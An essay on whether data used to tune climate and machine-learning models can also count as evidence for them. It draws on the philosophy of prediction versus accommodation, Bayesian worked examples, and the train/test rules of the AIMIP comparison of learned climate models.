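The Hadley Centre used the historical warming record to reject a version of its model, and IPSL used it to choose among finished runs. On a form with only the question "Did you tune to historical warming?", both could have answered no, and readers would not have learned about either use.

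### The dispute over using the record

Modelers disagree about whether they should tune to twentieth-century warming. Of the 23 centers that replied to the 2014 poll, eight (35 percent) rated the warming very important or decisive in developing their models, while seven (30 percent) would not consider it at all.

Modelers who leave twentieth-century warming out of tuning want to keep it as an independent test. They also have reason to distrust it as a target. Schmidt and colleagues note that scientists have had to correct older measurements, including temperatures from the early twentieth century, so a model tuned to the uncorrected figures would have reproduced their errors. The climate also fluctuates naturally, and the historical record shows only one of the paths it could have taken. A team that tunes its model to match every fluctuation in that record may be fitting chance. Hourdin and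 colleagues add that a model can match the past by combining too much sensitivity with too much aerosol cooling, and that such a model would exaggerate future warming.

Isaac Held, a climate scientist at GFDL, would give the record a lot of weight. In a blog post, Held (2016) argued that basic physics and other observations still allow a wide range of aerosol forcing and sensitivity. He asked whether a center that matches the warming without tuning was simply lucky. He prefers to study models that can plausibly explain twentieth-century temperatures, even if they fit some other observations less well. On this view, CM3w's droplet setting might be an acceptable compromise to get a realistic temperature history.

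Modelers willing to use the record still disagree about what they may adjust to match it, with some objecting to changing the forcing and others to changing the sensitivity. On RealClimate, Schmidt thought the Hamburg group was probably justified in avoiding a sensitivity of 7 K, since plenty of evidence rules out such a high value, but he did not think modelers should tune to a specific value. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge the concern but reply that their goal was to match the observed warming, and that they lowered the sensitivity to do so.

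Schmidt's distinction seems sound but is hard to apply. A team that has to lower a value from 7 K must choose where to stop, and the Hamburg team would have accepted a range of values. It discussed rejecting anything above 4 K and would probably have rejected anything below 2 K. The team published those limits along with its target, which let readers judge how closely it had steered the result.

### Aiming without meaning to

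Modelers who know how much the world has warmed can tune to it without intending to, as the Hamburg group argued in 2012. Hourdin and colleagues write that some centers say they do not tune to the warming, but that even a model's own developers would find this hard to verify. Development takes years, and each version inherits choices from earlier ones.

Modelers can also preserve a match with the historical warming record by choosing not to change a model. Mauritsen and Roeckner admit that when their institute prepared its earlier CMIP5 model, it avoided changing parameters that it thought would affect cloud feedbacks, and therefore climate sensitivity. For a long time it also saw no need to add the effect of aerosols on clouds, because the model's historical warming looked reasonable without it. These decisions helped preserve the match with the record, but they would not appear in a list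 of adjusted parameters.

Information about past warming can enter a model through its predecessor, as it did with GFDL's CM3. The developers did not tune CM3 directly to the temperature record. But Schmidt and colleagues report that the developers chose a version of its atmosphere partly because its ratio of forcing to a quick estimate of sensitivity was within about 15 percent of the previous model's. They made that comparison because the previous model had simulated historical warming reasonably well. Even so, CM3 warmed much less than the real world did.

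Modelers can know the observed warming and still produce a model that doesn't match it. Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues tested the CMIP6 models against observed temperatures from 1850 to 2014, allowing for natural fluctuations and measurement error, and half of the models failed on the global average. Unintended tuning is probably common, but it is too weak or too inconsistent to make models agree with the record.

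Voosen's article quoted Held as saying that "all models have tuned it". Held later elaborated that it is reasonable to assume some tuning, "implicit if not explicit", in models that fit the warming well. He also doubted that sorting models into tuned and untuned was very useful. He supported transparency, but warned that unintended tuning is hard to measure and that other scientists can seldom act on the details of a model's development.

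This is a fair objection to long development histories, but the examples from Hamburg, the Hadley Centre and IPSL show that a few specific facts can be useful. Schmidt and colleagues recommend separating a model's targets from results its developers merely monitored, which a center usually acts on only if they leave an acceptable range. They also tabulate how each of the six American centers used historical trends. The entry for the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado is "Yes/No". A reasonable temperature trend was the center's main measure of success, and one of its earlier models had to meet it, but the developers did not explicitly tune for it.

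## Whether evidence used to build a model can also support it

Held doubted that sorting models into tuned and untuned was very useful. A critic could go further and argue that a model's history may be irrelevant, because a model that matches twentieth-century warming does so however its developers achieved the match. A record of tuning is worth keeping only if using evidence to build a model changes what that evidence shows.

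Philosophers debated this question long before climate models existed. In the 1840s William Whewell held that if a theory correctly foretells something surprising, luck cannot explain the success, so the theory must be true. John Stuart Mill dismissed such successes as suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The dispute continues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers it up to recent years.

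### What makes evidence new

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos considered a result new to a theory if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. Around 1970 Lakatos judged whole research programs this way. Scientists protect the core of a program by adjusting the assumptions around it, and he counted an adjustment as progress only if the revised theory also predicted some unexpected fact.

Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers knew this well before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that the drift still counted as new evidence for general relativity, because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. Michael Gardner later called this property use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a model if nobody used it to construct that model.

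Climate modelers need Zahar's definition, which counts evidence as new if it was not used to build the model, because nearly everything they can check a model against has already happened. The warming since 1900 would be old evidence for every current model if only dates mattered. Under Zahar's definition, it is old for the Hamburg model, whose developers used it, but arguably new for a model from a center that kept it out of development.

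The change of definition creates problems. Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that it is harder to find out what evidence a scientist used than to look up a date. Theorists who know a result may also shape a theory to fit it without noticing, as the Hamburg group warned. Some philosophers object to letting a theorist's private intentions decide how good the evidence is.

John Worrall's version of use-novelty depends less on intentions. He looks at free parameters, the numbers that a general theory leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, leaves open the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory. According to Worrall,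 they give the wave theory no support, because the physicist needed them to fill in the missing number. If the theory with that number filled in correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that does support the wave theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall again denied that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a result if its author designed it to fit, and predicts the result if it fits without such design. Roger White focuses on what each kind of success shows about the theorist. He compares theorists to archers, whose aim may be good or bad. A successful prediction is evidence that the theorist's methods are well aimed at the truth. If the theory accommodates the result, its design already explains the fit, so observers learn nothing about the theorist's aim.

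A thought experiment by Patrick Maher illustrates the same point. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical, but most people would trust the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in a billion billion billion, so the second person probably has a method for predicting them.

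Marc Lange changed one detail of the example, making the coin alternate between tails and heads throughout. The two people's forecasts for the hundredth toss then seem about equally good. Anyone can see the pattern, so it hardly matters whether a forecaster saw the earlier tosses first. The history of a forecast matters most to people who cannot judge its basis directly.

Many philosophers are now weak predictivists, meaning they value successful prediction as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. Strong predictivists think prediction is better in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, finds it "rather mysterious" that a hypothesis's origins should matter in themselves.

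### The argument against double-counting

Double-counting means using the same evidence both to adjust a model and to argue that the model is good. Climate scientists commonly treat it as a mistake. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, quote the 2013 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation". The argument behind this rule goes roughly as follows:

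1. A modeler who tunes a model chooses parameter values that make its output agree with the data.
2. The model was therefore bound to agree with those data.
3. Data support a model only if the model could have failed to agree with them.
4. So data that a modeler used for tuning do not support the model.

Modelers tune a model to agree with data, but they don't always succeed. A straight line can't follow a circle, whatever its slope. Half the CMIP6 models failed to match historical temperatures that their developers already knew. Agreement with tuning data is therefore evidence that the model is at least capable of fitting them.

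Ronald Giere completed the argument in 1984, writing that facts a scientist builds into a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson answered with a counterexample. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back, and 600 are black. The hypothesis that about 60 percent of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from these data, and the data support it very well. A strict rule that data used to build a hypothesis can't support it would also rule out opinion polls.

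Deborah Mayo found the error in Giere's reasoning. Giere showed only that a fitted hypothesis will agree with whatever data turn up, but his conclusion requires that it would agree even if it were false. Suppose a teacher adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. The announced figure would have agreed with the scores whatever they were, but it would not have agreed with them if it were false.

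Mayo would therefore ask how likely a model was to match its data if it was wrong. If a match was very unlikely, the model has passed what she calls a severe test, even if its builders used the data to build it. The teacher's average passes such a test. If a climate model's developers can always reach the observed warming by choosing a convenient aerosol forcing, the match is not a severe test of the model's sensitivity, because the model would match with the wrong sensitivity too.

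Severity also explains why some uses of data are worse than others. Mayo discusses a study that compared many features of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several strong correlations. A researcher who checks 100 unrelated pairs against the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about five to look significant by chance. Someone who picks out those five and proposes a theory about them has run a test that a false theory could easily pass.

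### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober have a more practical worry about fitted models. Measurements contain errors, so even a perfect theory should miss them slightly. Suppose someone measures a quantity at times 1, 2 and 3 and gets 6, 9 and 15. The line y = 5t misses the first two measurements by 1 and hits the third. The curve y = 1.5t² − 1.5t + 6 goes through all three. If the quantity grows in a straight line, the curve has matched the measurement errors along with the trend. At time 4 it gives 24, while the line gives 20. This is called overfitting, and an overfitted model fits old data closely but predicts new data badly.

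*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is a bad method only when it lacks protection against overfitting. Somebody who measures a desk at 150 centimeters and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide has accommodated the data but done nothing wrong, because there is one number to estimate and little room to fit noise.

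In Hitchcock and Sober's main example, two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie looks at all of it before she builds hers. If an outsider can inspect both theories and calculate how well each balances fit against simplicity, Hitchcock and Sober think it adds nothing to know that Penny predicted some of the data. But if the outsider does not know what the theories are or how the two women arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more, because she probably did not overfit and Annie might have.

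Most people who read a table of model results know even less than that outsider. They cannot work out how flexible the model was, and often they don't know whether the modeler predicted the data, as Penny did, or fitted the model to them, as Annie did.

### The Bayesian challenge

In 2013 many climate scientists took it for granted that modelers need separate data for tuning and for testing. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued that one of the main theories of evidence does not imply this requirement, and that under that theory double-counting (using the same data for both) is "entirely proper".

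The theory is Bayesian. A Bayesian represents confidence as a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. For two rival models M and N and some evidence E, the rule is:

P(M | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | N)] × [P(M) / P(N)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | M), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if M is true. The last ratio is the odds before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the odds afterward. If E is ten times as probable under M as under N, the odds on M rise tenfold.

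A model with a free parameter is really a family of models, one for each value. To get the likelihood of a whole family, a Bayesian takes the average over its members, weighted by how plausible each value was before the data came in:

P(E | M) = P(E | M₁) × P(M₁ | M) + P(E | M₂) × P(M₂ | M) + …

Werndl's lecture slides, *What constitutes evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, illustrate the idea with two families, y = mt and y = nt². Her eleven data points fit best with m = 5 and n = 2. The three measurements above give the same best values and are few enough to work through by hand.

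In this illustration, m and n are each a whole number from 1 to 5, with all five values equally plausible beforehand. The measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so the likelihood of each member is proportional to exp(−S/8), where S is the sum of its squared misses. The line y = 5t misses by 1, 1 and 0, so S is 2 and the likelihood is exp(−0.25), or 0.779. Both columns of likelihoods leave out the same constant, which cancels when we divide one likelihood by another.

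| Value of m or n | S for y = mt | Likelihood | S for y = nt² | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | below 0.0001 | 86 | below 0.0001 |
| 2 | 122 | below 0.0001 | 26 | 0.0388 |
| 3 | 54 | 0.0012 | 162 | below 0.0001 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.1738 | 494 | below 0.0001 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7788 | 1,022 | below 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.1907 | | 0.0078 |

The measurements set the parameter, raising the probability of m = 5 among the straight lines from 20 percent to 82 percent. They also favor the straight-line family over the other by 0.1907 to 0.0078, or about 25 to 1. Someone who began with even odds between the two families should now be 96 percent confident in the straight line. Both results come from a single calculation that uses each measurement once.

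Worrall would answer that in cases like this, one measurement is enough to fix m and the other two can then be used for testing, so no measurement is counted twice. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data this way wastes information. When measurements contain errors, each one helps to estimate m and is also evidence about which family to choose.

In the example, the straight line has more support because its members fit better on average. A family's support also depends on how plausible its best-fitting members were beforehand. Suppose earlier experiments had shown that m was almost certainly 3 or less, leaving only a 1 percent chance each for 4 and 5. The line y = 5t would fit just as well, but the family's average would fall to about 0.0099 and its advantage would shrink to 1.3 to 1. GFDL's CM3w had a similar weakness because its cloud setting was unrealistic.

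According to Steele and Werndl, climate scientists use the same data to both tune and test models more often than they admit. They cite a 2002 study in which Harvey and Kaufmann compared past temperatures with simple models, some of which included natural and human influences on the climate and others only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann varied the aerosol forcing from 0 to −3 watts per square meter and the climate sensitivity from 1 to 5 °C to find the best fit. Every good match included natural influences and had an aerosol forcing between −1.5 and 0. The same temperatures therefore narrowed the range of aerosol forcing and counted against the models without natural influences.

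### Where double-counting still goes wrong

Steele and Werndl still consider some uses of evidence mistaken, such as updating on the same evidence twice. In their example, a detective finds an expensive earring and some hair at a murder scene and concludes that the rich lady visiting the manor did it. The detective cannot then cite the earring as a further reason to suspect her. In the example with three measurements, someone who made this mistake would multiply 25 by 25 to get odds of about 600 to 1, or 99.8 percent confidence instead of 96 percent.

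A climate modeler could make the detective's mistake of counting the same evidence twice without noticing. The models under consideration are there partly because modelers discarded earlier versions that clashed with the observations. The modeler counts those observations again by treating the remaining models as if nobody had yet compared them with the observations. Steele and Werndl say the remedy is to work out how plausible the models would have been without the evidence, and admit that this is tricky.

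A good fit does not support a very flexible family of models. Werndl's example is a polynomial with 100 free parameters, which can fit almost any 100 data points. Similarly, the family y = at² + bt + c can fit almost any three. It fits 6, 9 and 15 perfectly, but it would also have fitted 6, 9 and 2, so the perfect fit is no reason to believe in that family.

The comparison also covers only the models somebody has thought of. To say that the evidence makes a model more credible overall, not just better than its known rivals, a Bayesian has to estimate how probable the evidence would be if every known model were wrong. Nobody can calculate that probability, because it depends on theories that haven't been written down. This is a serious problem for forecasts of the climate in 2100, when processes that hardly matter today may matter a great deal. Steele and Werndl conclude that strong claims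 for climate models may often be unjustified, but they say double-counting is not to blame and setting aside part of the past data would not help.

### Other theories of evidence

Steele and Werndl (2016) later asked in *Model-Selection Theory* whether other accounts of evidence lead to the same conclusion. They argued that this depends on the account, and that no major account fully supports the usual rule.

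They did find a special case in which the early data only tune and the later data only test, as Worrall describes. In their example, two formulas each have three free parameters and no allowance for error, and all parameter settings are equally plausible. Three data points leave only one possible version of each formula and favor neither formula. One surviving version gives 10 for a fourth point and the other gives about 11.1. The measurement is 10, which rules out the second formula. But this division between tuning and testing depends on having no allowance for error, and most scientific models include one.

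Classical hypothesis testing allows double-counting almost as freely as the Bayesian approach. A researcher uses the data to find a range of acceptable values for each parameter, and concludes that a model needs an influence if the range for its parameter excludes zero. Steele and Werndl describe a 2007 study of temperatures from 1940 to 2005 that compared 16 combinations of four influences. Greenhouse gases, sulfate pollution and volcanic eruptions passed the test, but changes in the sun did not. The study used the same temperatures to measure each effect and to decide which effects belonged in the model.

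Cross-validation comes closer to the usual rule. The researcher leaves out one data point, tunes the model on the rest and measures the error in predicting the omitted point. After doing this for every point, the researcher averages the errors. In an example with six data points, Steele and Werndl compare a formula that uses two inputs with a simpler one that uses only one of them. The larger formula necessarily fits the six points better. But its average error on the omitted points is 19.0, compared with 13.8 for the simpler formula, so cross-validation favors the simpler one.

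Each of those checks uses data that was not used in the tuning, so use-novelty matters here. But every point eventually serves as a test, and the researcher then tunes the winning formula on all six. Strictly speaking, that is still double-counting, but cross-validation does prevent the researcher from judging a particular fit by the points that produced it.

Another method, the Akaike information criterion, skips the left-out points and charges a penalty instead. In the version for small samples, a model's score is its misfit plus

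p/n + p(p + 1) / [n(n − p − 1)]

where p is the number of free parameters and n the number of data points. Lower scores are better. In the same six-point example the two formulas have almost equal misfits, 3.64 for the larger and 3.65 for the simpler. The larger one has three parameters and pays a penalty of 1.50, while the simpler one has two and pays 0.67. The simpler formula wins again, by 4.31 to 5.14. Steele and Werndl interpret the penalty as the price of having already used the data for tuning. With a very large sample, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

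Neither method transfers easily to a global climate model. Applying the penalty requires counting the free parameters, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* notes that this number is poorly defined for climate models. Cross-validation would require retuning the model for every piece of data left out, and modelers won't repeat a months-long process dozens of times. They can only keep some observations out of the tuning and say which ones.

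### Replies to Steele and Werndl

Gerhard Schurz tried to save Worrall's rule by limiting it to cases where a modeler could have fitted the general theory to any data. In those cases, a good fit cannot raise confidence in the theory, and Bayesians agree. If the theory could have failed to fit, we learn something from its success beyond the data used in tuning. Steele and Werndl consider this a charitable reading of Worrall. It leaves little of the original rule, because applying it requires knowing how flexible the theory is. Knowing that someone tuned the theory is not enough to determine that.

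Mathias Frisch (2014) defends the climate scientists in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, arguing that weak predictivism is true of climate models. A model may have features that make it trustworthy but are "epistemically opaque", meaning that people can hardly detect them by looking at the model. Success on data that nobody used for tuning is evidence that the model has these features. Success on the tuning data is weaker evidence, because tuning could have produced it without them.

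Frisch also warns that people can apply a correct logic badly, since Bayes's rule doesn't stop a modeler from exaggerating how much a match proves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this point. It reads Steele and Werndl's argument narrowly, as showing only that no general law of logic forbids using the same data for both tuning and support, which Frisch can accept.

In the newest contribution to the debate, Dellsén argues instead that accommodated data have an advantage of their own. A scientist who has already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to fake or massage the data that will test it, while one who fits a hypothesis to existing data does not. Dellsén suggests that tuning should therefore give people an extra reason to trust climate models, since even a determined skeptic cannot accuse the modelers of inventing the observations to suit the model. This seems right,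 but it addresses only the worry that scientists faked or massaged the data, not the worry that a wrong model could have matched genuine data.

Steele and Werndl seem to have won the argument about logic, since a blanket ban on double-counting would rule out Howson's urn example and much of ordinary statistics. But the Bayesian calculation requires a list of the candidates, the prior plausibility of each parameter value, and the fit of every member of the family, including those that fit badly. A reader who sees only the finished line y = 5t and its three small errors has none of this information and can't tell whether the builder tried five straight lines or five thousand curves. A statement of what the builder adjusted, and to which data, would let that reader begin a proper calculation.

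Douglas and Magnus make the same point with an example about honesty, in which three scientists each have a theory that fits the evidence. The first correctly predicts a result from her theory before testing it. The second collects the evidence first and changes her theory to fit. The third does the same in secret, then claims she predicted the result. Douglas and Magnus quote Gardner, who considered this kind of lie "akin to fabricating experimental results". Her lie would be harmless if the order of events made no difference to the evidence.

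Dellsén adds in a footnote that if prediction is valuable as a sign of something else, it cannot raise anyone's confidence until that person learns that it was a prediction. On this view, a center that kept the warming record out of its tuning has done good science, but its readers do not benefit unless the center tells them.

### What a reader gains from disclosure

A calculation with illustrative input probabilities shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose a reader wants to know whether an AI model has some ability and starts out 50 percent confident that it does. The developer then publishes a high score on a test of that ability. The model counts as exposed to the test if the developer used the test in training, in choosing among versions or as a reward.

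Suppose a model that was not exposed to the test has a 0.9 probability of scoring high if it has the ability and 0.1 if it lacks it. For a model that was exposed, suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, because a model that has practiced for a test can often pass without the general skill. If the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability before the test, Bayes's rule gives the probability that it has the ability after a high score as the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

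| What the reader knows | High score if the model has the ability | High score if it lacks the ability | Reader's confidence after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Exposed | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Nothing, so exposure is a coin flip | 0.925 | 0.45 | 67% |

The bottom row averages the two above it, assuming that exposure is equally likely whether or not the model has the ability. A reader who knows nothing about exposure ends up at 67 percent, which is far too low for a clean test and too high for an exposed one. A reader who learns that the model was exposed moves only from 50 percent to 54 after seeing the score.

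A high score is also a reason to suspect exposure, because exposed models get high scores more often. Seeing the score raises the reader's estimate of the chance of exposure from 50 percent to 64 percent, which is why 67 is closer to 54 than to 90.

Douglas and Magnus suggest that when people cannot tell whether a scientist predicted a result or accommodated it, they can presume accommodation. A reader who applied this cautious policy to AI scores would always arrive at 54 percent. The policy protects against inflated scores but loses most of the value of scores that aren't inflated. A developer that kept its test clean would benefit from saying so, provided readers had some reason to believe it.

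How much disclosure matters depends mainly on the 0.8, the chance that a model with exposure scores high without the ability. If exposure raised that chance only from 0.1 to 0.2, a reader who knew about the exposure would still be 83 percent confident that the model had the ability, and a bare yes or no about exposure would hardly be worth asking for. To use a disclosure well, readers need some idea of how much the exposure could have raised the score.

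## Whether the line between target and test survives in learned models

The Hamburg group could mark on a diagram the eight cloud settings it usually tuned, and name the observations it tuned them to match. Nobody can write such a list for a neural network, because in a sense every weight is a tuned parameter and the whole training set is the target. Developers hold some data back for testing, but those data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a network that has learned the quirks of that source will do well on both.

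### Prediction by a trained network

People who build neural networks call every output a prediction, even when the input was in the training data. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ask which of these outputs count as predictions in the philosophers' sense. They start from Roger White's version of the distinction between accommodation and prediction.

White pictured theorists as selecting a theory off a shelf rather than molding one into shape. This suits neural networks well. The architecture determines which settings of the weights are possible, and training selects one of them. Once the weights are fixed, each input leads to a definite output, much as a theory and some starting conditions entail a result. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore define the two terms roughly like this:

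- **Accommodation:** the network's output is correct, and training selected the network to give that output for that input.
- **Prediction:** the network's output is correct, and training did not select the network to give it for that input.

Whether an output is correct depends on some standard outside the network, such as a pathologist's diagnosis.

Taken literally, these definitions would make every correct answer on an unseen input a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti reject that reading because they think training selects for patterns, not for individual inputs. They borrow the idea of a real pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Describing a picture made of 900 black and white dots normally takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the dots form five evenly spaced black bars, a much shorter description is enough, so the pattern counts as real. A trained network is likewise a compact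 description of how inputs relate to outputs. They say that if a new input contains only patterns the network learned in training, then training selected the network to handle that input too.

They illustrate this with a small network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. They trained it on up to 32,000 patches of tissue from one Dutch hospital, holding back two of that hospital's ten slides. They then tested it on the held-back slides and on all 34,904 patches from another hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently. They measured the AUC, the chance that the network rates a random cancerous patch as more suspicious than a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network. Over five training runs, the AUC averaged 0.98 on the held-back slides and 0.94 at the other hospital.

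The held-back slides share the signs of cancer and the staining of the training slides. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore count correct answers on them as pure accommodation, although the network had never seen them. Slides from the other hospital share the signs of cancer but not the staining, so correct answers there are part accommodation and part prediction. A pure prediction would require an input with no familiar patterns, which the network could classify correctly only by luck.

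### Measuring distance from the training data

To place an output between the two extremes, Pizzochero and Ratti propose a prediction score. The cancer network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1. Patches that the network treats alike have arrows pointing in similar directions. The score is

S = D / √2

where D is the average distance from the new patch's arrow to those of its nearest training patches. None of the numbers is negative, so two arrows can be at most a right angle apart, which makes D equal to √2 and S equal to 1. If the new patch coincides with its neighbors, S is 0.

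With ten neighbors, the median score for correct answers at the other hospital was 0.11, or an angle of about 9 degrees. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Wrong answers had a median of 0.19. Among correct answers, the network was less confident in those with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successful outputs are much closer to accommodation than to prediction, and that the more an output resembles a true prediction, the more likely it is to be wrong.

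They found something similar in ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters trained on data from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that entered a curated database in 2026, hid 15 percent of each sequence and had the model fill the gaps. The median score for its correct answers was 0.17, again with ten neighbors. Most new entries in the database are related to old ones, so a recent date doesn't guarantee that a test is independent of the training data.

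The cancer example shows a weakness in the score. With 1,000 neighbors, correct answers had a median score of 0.18 on the held-back slides and 0.19 at the other hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity as further evidence of accommodation. But they also say that answers at the first hospital are pure accommodation and answers at the other are mixed, and the scores barely differ between the two.

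The likely reason is that they measure distance as the network represents it. A network that has learned to ignore staining will place differently stained patches close together, which is partly why it succeeds at another hospital. A low score can therefore mean either that the input really was similar to the training data or that the network learned to ignore how it differed. Learning to ignore irrelevant differences is an achievement, but the score doesn't distinguish it from similarity to the training data.

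### A matter of degree

Even if nearly every success is accommodation, it still matters whether a developer trained on the test data. A network could memorize its 32,000 training patches without learning anything about cancer, and it would then answer almost perfectly on those patches but do no better than chance on the held-back slides. The 0.98 therefore rules out pure memorization, even though Pizzochero and Ratti would call correct answers on both sets pure accommodation. It doesn't rule out a network that relies on the first hospital's staining, but the 0.94 is evidence against that, because such a network should do much worse on slides with different staining.

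Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success at another hospital justifies more confidence in a model. They think a model earns confidence when its answers remain correct as its inputs change, whether or not those answers count as predictions. Judging such a success requires knowing how the test differed from the training data. In a footnote, they point out that the training sets of many popular models are not public, so users cannot tell how those models were constructed and can hardly apply such criteria. On their account, disclosure is still useful but has to include more than whether the test items were absent from training, because that is not enough if thousands of very similar items were present.

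Their definitions also barely cover the choices developers make, such as how many layers a network has, when to stop training and which of several finished networks to keep. If developers consult the test data when making these choices, they select for good results on those data without training on them. Pizzochero and Ratti avoided this by using each network as it stood after the last round of training and basing no choices on either test.

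A skeptic might object that, by their argument, even Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend starlight could count as accommodation, because patterns in the data he already had also reflected how gravity works. They reply that Einstein also selected his theory to satisfy principles that did not come from the data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The constraints on a neural network are generic and contain almost nothing about its subject. By this reasoning, because a conventional climate model is built on the equations of fluid motion, it can predict in a way that a network trained on weather records cannot. A recent comparison of learned climate models allows a rough check of that idea.

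### Climate rules for learned models

Neural networks trained on past weather can now simulate decades of climate with a small fraction of the usual computation. In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) compared training such a network to tuning a conventional model. Either kind of model can reproduce the observations without getting the physics right. They warned against testing models on their own training data and called for a trusted independent party to run regular comparisons. To prevent "metric hacking", in which a group trains or tunes a model to score well as a shortcut to building a good one, they proposed requiring every group to show results on all the metrics, since optimizing for all of them at once would be nearly impossible.

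The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) put several of these ideas into practice. *AIMIP Phase 1 Specification* (Bretherton, 2025) contains most of its rules. Christopher Bretherton works at the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes Olmo 3. Participants receive observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice extent, and their models simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 through 2024. The models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. Participants may use 1979–2014 for training and for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that people pick, such as network size. They must reserve 2015–2024 for testing.

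Participants also could not use carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a network could then learn when major El Niños happened instead of how they affect the atmosphere. The institute had found that such inputs can improve results for the training years while making them worse for other years.

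Under this rule, ACE2.1, the institute's own entry, warmed less than the real world, although a similar version that received carbon dioxide had not had this problem. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. But carbon dioxide and temperature rise together, so it is hard to say whether the earlier version had learned the effect of carbon dioxide or only that later years are warmer. Models could still get the same information from sea surface temperatures, which are rising too. An anonymous referee on the journal's discussion page for *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) called these temperatures a "back-door".

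Six groups submitted eight models to AIMIP, which expects open weights and detailed documentation of training, including how developers tuned hyperparameters and selected the final model. The table shows the years the groups reported. Validation years are held out of training, but developers consult them when choosing settings or deciding when to stop training, so they are no more an independent test than the training years are.

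| Model | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1 | 1979–2008 | 2009–2014 |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | 1979–2013 | 2014 |
| Monthly Diffusion | 1985–2014 | 1979–1984 |
| DLESyM | 1983–June 2016 | 2016–2017 |
| cBottle | Up to 2014 | Not stated in the AIMIP paper |
| NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD | Not stated in the AIMIP paper | Not stated in the AIMIP paper |

Even this simple record helps in judging the models. Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, note that the test years are warmer than the training years, so the models are tested somewhat beyond the conditions they were trained on. Hall and Molina (2026), in *Monthly Diffusion v0.9*, report validating their model on the six years before its training period. Those years were cooler, so validating on them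 could reveal little about problems the model might have in a warmer climate.

### The DLESyM disclosure

DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, broke the rule about the test years. Its developers submitted a model from an earlier paper without retraining it, and its training data ran to June 2016, which included 1.5 of the 10 test years. Henn and colleagues disclose this in their description of the model and acknowledge that it may have given DLESyM some advantage in the test. They add that DLESyM was not trained on data from 1979–1982, which the other groups were free to use.

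In the earlier paper, *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation*, Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues (2024) also report that they validated the atmospheric part of DLESyM on a year of data from 2016–2017. The AIMIP paper does not mention this use of test data. In total, about 2.5 of the 10 test years played some part in building the model.

Readers can use these dates to estimate how much the published error might understate DLESyM's error for unseen years. If training removed all the model's average error for the 18 months it covered, the average over the whole decade would be 0.85 times the average over the remaining eight and a half years. The true error would then be about 18 percent larger than the published one. If the validation year's error was also removed, the true error would be a third larger. These assumptions about the exposed months are deliberately pessimistic,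 but the estimates leave out any help that training on the warm conditions of 2015 and 2016 gave the model in later years.

AIMIP has published the monthly output of every model, so readers can leave out the exposed years and score DLESyM again on the rest. A fair comparison requires scoring the other models on the same shorter period.

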